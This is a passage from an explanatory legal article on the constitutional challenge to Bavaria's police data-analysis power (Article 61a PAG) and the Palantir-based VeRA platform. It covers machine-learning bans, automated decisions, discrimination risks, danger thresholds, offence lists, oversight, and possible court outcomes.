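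### Does the article allow more than matching?

Article 61a lets the police "merge" and "process" data to gain new insights, but it doesn't mention analysis. The government says that officers evaluate the facts using their own abilities and experience, without further help from the system. It argues that the limits on method bring VeRA closer to a simple comparison of data. The ministry gave a similar account in 2022, saying that the software links and displays information while officers form and test hypotheses.

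Moini reads the words differently, because EU data protection law defines processing to cover almost anything a computer can do with personal data. Article 61 of the same act already permits simple comparisons, so Article 61a must permit something more. The bans on self-learning systems and automated decisions would also make little sense for a tool that could only find matching names. Görlitz, quoted by heise online, called products like Gotham "extremely complex predictive policing or prediction and analysis systems", though that describes the product rather than Bavaria's configuration of it.

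The rule about matching results is the state's best answer, because it is in the article itself. Moini says an officer could still run an open search for statistical anomalies, but that stretches the text, since an unusual pattern does not obviously "match" a search term. A better objection is that Article 61a does not limit how many searches an officer may build on one another. An officer can start with a name, search every linked phone number, then search every person linked to those numbers, and assemble a detailed profile from results that all match.

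### A model that has stopped learning

Moini welcomes the Bavarian ban on self-learning systems and accepts that it reduces the interference, since VeRA may not learn from police data while officers use it. But he objects that the system can learn before officers start using it.

Developers prepare training data, use a program to derive a model from it, and then put the model to use. Some models keep adapting during use, while others stay fixed once training ends. A company could train a model to recognise people who resemble past offenders and deliver it to the police in fixed form. On Moini's reading, the ban would not cover this model because it no longer learns, yet its results could be as hard to explain as those of a model that does, and it would keep any bias from its training. Petri made the same point about the bill.

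Moini concludes that the police could use predictive policing, in which software estimates risks from data, as long as the model is fixed. Benamor took the opposite view in the journal *Bayerische Verwaltungsblätter* in 2025. There is a good argument for Benamor's view, because the government intended the ban to exclude the dangers the court had described, and a fixed model with untraceable results would bring back one of the most important. The court could interpret "self-learning systems" to include models created by machine learning. But officers and citizens would have to work out the term's meaning for themselves, and a short definition in the article would have prevented the dispute.

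The evidence that VeRA contains such a model is thin. To show that Gotham uses AI, Moini cites Palantir's website, a letter from its chief executive, a promotional video about military decisions and an article on a commercial website. None of these is an inspection of VeRA, and the ministry has said that the platform offers no machine learning. This weakens Moini's prediction that VeRA will produce untraceable results, but it does not defeat the challenge to the article, because that challenge depends on whether Bavaria could lawfully switch such functions on.

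### When an officer adopts the computer's assessment

An officer orders almost every police measure, so a ban on decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing leaves a large gap. Software could classify someone as dangerous, and an officer could agree after a brief look and order surveillance. Legal scholars disagree about how thorough the human review must be before a decision no longer counts as automated.

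In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on the score. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. It had argued, in effect, that the bank made the decision.

 If VeRA produced risk scores and officers nearly always followed them, the same reasoning could make the scoring unlawful.

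Moini doubts that this protects people in Bavaria. The judgment concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, while paragraph 5 refers to a similar rule in the directive on data protection in policing, and the same standard may not apply. In the SCHUFA case it was also clear that a low score led to rejection almost every time. Police officers have discretion and consider other information, so it would be hard to prove that a computer's assessment was decisive, especially where a judge has to approve the next measure. Officers may still trust the result too much without realising it (automation bias).

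The judgment helps the state more than Moini allows, because it shows that a token human signature may not be enough. But it offers little practical help to people who never learn that a score existed. Moini also says citizens cannot be expected to trace the ban from a Bavarian article through an EU directive to a judgment on credit scores.

### No rules against discrimination

If a law allows statistical analysis of large amounts of data, the 2023 ruling requires sufficient data quality and precautions against discriminatory effects. Article 61a contains no specific rules on either. Moini notes that a harmless-looking feature can stand in for a protected one, as a postcode might for ethnic origin. If the police then check people more often because the software selected them, they create more records about those people, which can appear to confirm the original selection.

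Moini suggests precautions such as balanced training data, audits, explainable results and measures against automation bias. Parliament would have to regulate at least the basics. According to Moini, Zöller told the Landtag that outsiders cannot transparently check the software's source code or how it works. The Fraunhofer review does not fill this gap because it checked for security flaws, not bias.

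The EU's AI Act may eventually add protection. Moini expects VeRA to count as a high-risk system under the Act's law enforcement rules, and wrote in 2025 that the relevant duties would probably apply from July 2027. The EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties would help only if VeRA is an AI system, which the ministry's description of it seems to contradict.

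The government says that the bans on self-learning systems and on automated decisions without human control considerably reduce the risk that a chance match leads to police action against someone. If the court accepts that VeRA may only find matching records, much of the GFF's discrimination argument no longer applies, because the strictest requirements concern statistical analysis. But even a plain search can reproduce uneven policing, because people whom officers stop more often have more records and so are more likely to appear in the results.

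## When police may run an analysis, who checks it, and where the case stands

How early the police may start an analysis also affects whose records turn up in VeRA. Two of the three powers in Article 61a apply as soon as there is an impending danger, which the GFF thinks is too early. The GFF also objects to the offences and legal interests that can justify an analysis, and to the lack of regular outside checks.

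### Concrete, identifiable and impending danger

Traditionally, German police may interfere with someone's rights only when there is a "concrete danger". For secret surveillance, the Federal Constitutional Court allows them to act earlier, when there is an "identifiable danger". The Bavarian government treats "impending danger" as equivalent to identifiable danger.

| Threshold | What the facts must show | Invented example |
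|---|---|---|
| Concrete danger | Harm is sufficiently likely in the near future if nobody intervenes | A man who has threatened to burn down a shop is driving there with petrol |
| Identifiable danger | A particular kind of incident may occur within a foreseeable time, and particular people will be involved | Two men known to the police have bought bomb-making chemicals and photographed several stations, but the police do not know which station they have chosen or when they will act |
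| Impending danger | Serious attacks are likely within a foreseeable time, because of either one person's behaviour or preparations for a particular kind of event | Someone has had bomb-making chemicals delivered to a village, and the police have no idea who |

The last example is based on one of Moini's. Article 11a lets the police rely on preparations alone, even if they know nothing about the people making them, and Article 61a does not limit whose data they may then analyse. Moini says the police could search for people merely because they fit a profile or live near the place of delivery.

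Finding an unknown buyer is an obvious use for VeRA, but the court requires the police to know something about the people involved. If they don't, a VeRA search of the village would mainly affect residents who have nothing to do with the chemicals.

The GFF has a different objection to the rule on individual behaviour. The court allows the police to act on a person's behaviour alone, without foreseeing a particular incident, only in terrorism cases. Its example is someone who enters Germany from a terrorist training camp abroad. Terrorists often plan for a long time, have no criminal record and strike in unpredictable places, so the police might otherwise notice them too late. Article 11a extends this exception to any serious attack on the interests it protects. The legislature intended this and gave rampages and planned killings for money as examples.

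Experts disagree about whether this is enough for paragraph 1. Zöller shares the GFF's view, Petri does not, despite having criticised much of the bill, and Benamor left the question open. Moini also quotes a Bundestag paper that describes the Bavarian threshold as largely undefined and clearly lower than the threshold of an identifiable danger.

### The Bavarian court's decision

German courts do not strike down a law if they can interpret it in line with the constitution. The Bavarian Constitutional Court (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof) took this approach on 13 March 2025 in *Verfassungsmäßigkeit der Eingriffsbefugnis in Art. 11a PAG*. According to Moini, the court narrowed both parts of the definition. The police may rely on individual behaviour only if they expect terrorist or comparable attacks. If they rely on preparations, they must follow the act's general rules on whom they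 may target, usually people who cause or control a danger.

Herrmann said that the decision had established the concept of impending danger in Bavarian police law and clarified the law, according to the Bavarian state government. The decision binds the Bavarian police and courts, but not the Federal Constitutional Court, which reviews the law against the federal constitution.

Moini also argues that the decision does not carry over to VeRA. It concerned Article 11a as a general power for unusual situations that parliament had not yet considered. The Bavarian court relied on how rarely the police could use that power for serious interferences, and even ruled out deep interferences with informational self-determination. Article 61a, which the court did not mention, is a permanent power to analyse data.

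The general rules on whom the police may target are also poorly suited to data analysis. They can cover people who own or control a property. If there were signs of a threat to a refugee shelter, Moini says, the police could analyse data on its residents, owners and managers, even if none of them were planning anything.

The state does have a precedent from 2016, when the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted "impending danger" in a federal police law so that the law met the court's standards. However, that law did not define the term and closely followed the wording of an earlier judgment, whereas Bavaria wrote its own, broader definition and explained why it wanted one. The court has also become less willing to uphold secret surveillance powers by interpreting them in this way. In November 2024 it refused to do this for a North Rhine-Westphalian rule on long-term observation, because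 a serious interference needs a precise law. Bavaria could have written the two restrictions into Article 61a, and the court may well ask why it did not.

The judges may answer much of this in an older case about several powers in the Police Tasks Act, including preventive detention and the police use of explosives. The court's First Senate heard arguments in that case on 7 July 2026. Impending danger was a central issue, according to *Bundesverfassungsgericht prüft Polizeiaufgabengesetz* (2026) by the BDK, a detectives' union. The BDK gave evidence, as did RAV (2026), a German lawyers' association. If the judges reject the definition of impending danger in Article 11a, two of VeRA's three powers will lose part of their trigger. Even if they accept the definition for the general power, the GFF can still argue that secret data analysis needs a stricter one.

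### A list of offences that Bavaria does not control

Paragraph 2 no. 1 relies on the list of offences in section 100b(2) of the federal Code of Criminal Procedure instead of an impending danger. The GFF says this power, like the rule on preparations, fails because the police do not have to know who will be involved.

It also objects that Article 61a refers to the list in section 100b without specifying a version, so the conditions for using VeRA change whenever the Bundestag amends that section. In 2021, for example, the Bundestag added commercial computer fraud by gangs and offences under foreign trade law. The Landtag cannot weigh an interference against offences that the Bundestag has not yet added.

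In 2022, the Federal Constitutional Court had already rejected a reference to the same list of offences in Bavaria's domestic intelligence law. The government cites the transitional rule for Hesse in its defence, but that rule applied for only a few months, so the list was unlikely to change in that time. Bavaria will find the objection to this reference the hardest to answer, but it could also fix this problem most easily, because the Landtag could copy the offences it wants into the article.

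Fixing the reference would leave open which offences belong on the list. Moini objects to including counterfeiting, gang theft, money laundering, computer fraud, and aggravated robbery in which nobody is injured. The court counts property as a particularly weighty interest only in narrow cases such as critical infrastructure.

In other cases, though, the court has allowed a law to refer to particularly serious offences instead of particularly weighty interests. Moini opposes applying that approach here because a legislature could then expand surveillance simply by raising maximum sentences. Even under that approach, parts of the list look doubtful. The court mainly treats an offence as particularly serious if the maximum sentence is more than five years, but section 100b also covers less serious forms of some offences with a maximum of exactly five. The list is so broad that, on Moini's reading,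 the expected forgery of a single banknote could be enough, though this example is rather theoretical because officers must also expect further similar offences.

For listed offences that only involve preparation or support, such as financing terrorism, the court requires a separate danger to whatever the offence is meant to protect. Paragraph 2 no. 1 does not include this condition, so the police could start an analysis merely because they expect another preparatory offence.

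### Bicycle thieves and cultural assets

The government concedes that the interests in paragraph 2 no. 2 are not particularly weighty, so the court can uphold that power only if it accepts that the interference is less serious.

For property, the professional or gang crime must be capable of seriously disturbing the public peace, but Moini thinks a professional bicycle thief might be enough. Benamor defends the provision by saying it concerns an especially serious way of committing crimes, not property as such. This fairly describes burglary gangs, which can frighten a whole neighbourhood. But the government also argues that a crime disturbs the public peace because it is organised. If that is true of every gang crime, the public peace condition excludes very little.

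The rule on cultural assets is even vaguer. It is unclear whether "supra-regional" means important beyond a district or beyond Bavaria. An earlier explanatory memorandum limited cultural assets to movable objects, which would protect a painting but not the church where it hangs. The Bavarian Constitutional Court doubted that limit but still found the term precise enough in Article 11a. Moini asks whether traditional festivals could also count.

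### If the interference is less serious

The GFF has a fallback argument if the court decides that the limits in paragraph 2 do make an analysis less intrusive. Under the sliding scale, the law would then need only an identifiable danger or a particularly weighty interest. Moini says that no. 1 meets neither condition, because the police need not know who is involved and the list includes property offences. No. 2 protects lesser interests, so it would need an identifiable danger, and Moini does not accept that an impending danger qualifies.

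Petri also considered the conditions in paragraph 2 inadequate. For no. 1, the state would have to persuade the court that the whole list is serious enough. The state has a better chance with no. 2. If the court accepts impending danger as equivalent to an identifiable danger, the GFF's main remaining objection to that power is that its terms are too vague. The trigger in paragraph 1 would then be upheld as well, because Moini accepts that its list of protected interests is strict enough. The outcome therefore depends more on the definition of impending danger in Article 11a than on any single offence or interest.

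### Who checks the police

People seldom learn about a secret analysis and so cannot sue over it, which is why the court relies on independent supervision to compensate. In 2016 it said that inspections of secret surveillance must take place no more than about two years apart. The 2023 ruling allows independent and internal data protection officers to divide the work and check samples. It also requires precautions against errors specific to complex analyses. These precautions may include legal rules for monitoring how the software develops.

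| Matter | What Bavarian law provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | The data protection commissioner can demand information and documents and enter police premises | A duty to inspect VeRA at regular intervals |
| Logging | Police must record why the legal conditions are met and log retrievals, links, disclosures and deletions, with reasons for each retrieval or disclosure | A rule that someone outside the police regularly examines the logs |
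| Notification | Nothing specific to analyses under Article 61a | A way for people to find out that an analysis included them |
| Error correction | Police must correct inaccurate personal data, and the system must report malfunctions | A procedure for finding wrong results based on accurate data |

Police can draw a wrong conclusion from an analysis even if every record is accurate. For example, an officer might see a witness's number in two suspects' phones and mistake the witness for a go-between. Correcting the records would not prevent this kind of mistake.

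The government says that the data protection impact assessment provides external control by an independent body. Petri disagreed in a statement on the bill because nothing ensures that the police will act on his comments. An assessment before launch also cannot show how officers use the platform afterwards, and neither can the Fraunhofer review, which the law did not require.

The government also argues that the analysis needs no further controls because controls already apply when the police collect the data. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling, which treats an analysis as a separate interference. The detailed logs are a safeguard, and Petri can ask for them at any time, but whether he does depends on his priorities and staff. A future commissioner could legally leave VeRA unchecked for years.

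### The Bavarian complaint and its two sister cases

The court has not yet ruled on the Bavarian complaint or on the GFF's second complaint against Hesse, according to the GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. The court has served the Hessian complaint on the other parties, but the GFF does not mention this step for the Bavarian one. The Hessian case therefore seems to be further along, as one would expect, since it was filed in June 2024, more than a year before the Bavarian case.

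The second Hessian case (1 BvR 1557/24) raises a similar issue, because the GFF says the rewritten law leaves essential rules to the police instead of setting them in the statute. A judgment would show how much detail the court now expects parliaments to put in the law, and could weaken Bavaria's defence before the court reaches the Bavarian case.

The complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia (1 BvR 1908/22) ended without such guidance. The GFF filed it in October 2022, the state extensively amended its law in late 2025, and the court declined to hear the case in February 2026. In an interview for Eickstädt and Kurz's *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), Görlitz says that the amendment disposed of the complaint. This is the GFF's explanation rather than the court's, but it is plausible because a judgment on rules that no longer applied would have had little practical effect. The court's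 refusal to hear the complaint does not mean that it approved either version of the law.

Bavaria could try the same thing. If the Landtag thoroughly rewrote Article 61a, the court might decline this complaint too, and the GFF would have to challenge the new version within a year. An amendment could give the complainants much of what they want, but it would delay a ruling on whatever the Landtag left unchanged.

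Copying the list of offences into Article 61a would probably not end the case, because it would remove only one of the objections. Since the older complaint about impending danger was made in 2018, the Landtag has moved the definition to a new article and changed the list of interests it protects, according to a press release from the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof. Hong (2024), in *Stellungnahme*, told the Federal Constitutional Court that the complaint also covered the current, essentially unchanged version of the act. The court still heard the case in 2026.

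### What a ruling would mean for VeRA

The court could decline to hear the complaint, as it does with most of the thousands it receives each year. VeRA would then continue as before. If the judges upheld the article but interpreted it narrowly, VeRA would also continue, but the police might have to identify likely participants before searching or limit some searches to terrorism.

Even if the GFF wins, the court is unlikely to ban the technology. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, notes that in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on how security authorities handle information, the court demanded better laws instead of rejecting a tool. It could declare Article 61a void, as it did with the Hamburg provision, which would remove the police's legal basis for using VeRA to avert dangers. But a transition period like the one for Hesse is more likely, because the Bavarian police already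 rely on the software. Strict interim conditions would probably apply, and they could immediately rule out most property cases.

The judges could also strike down only parts of the article. Without paragraph 2, the police could no longer use VeRA against burglary gangs and organised fraud, but could still use it for threats to life and the security of the state. If the judges also removed the words "impending danger" from paragraph 1, the police would have to wait for a concrete danger. They could still search almost all their data, including the records of witnesses and victims, unless the court decides that even a strict threshold cannot justify an analysis on that scale.
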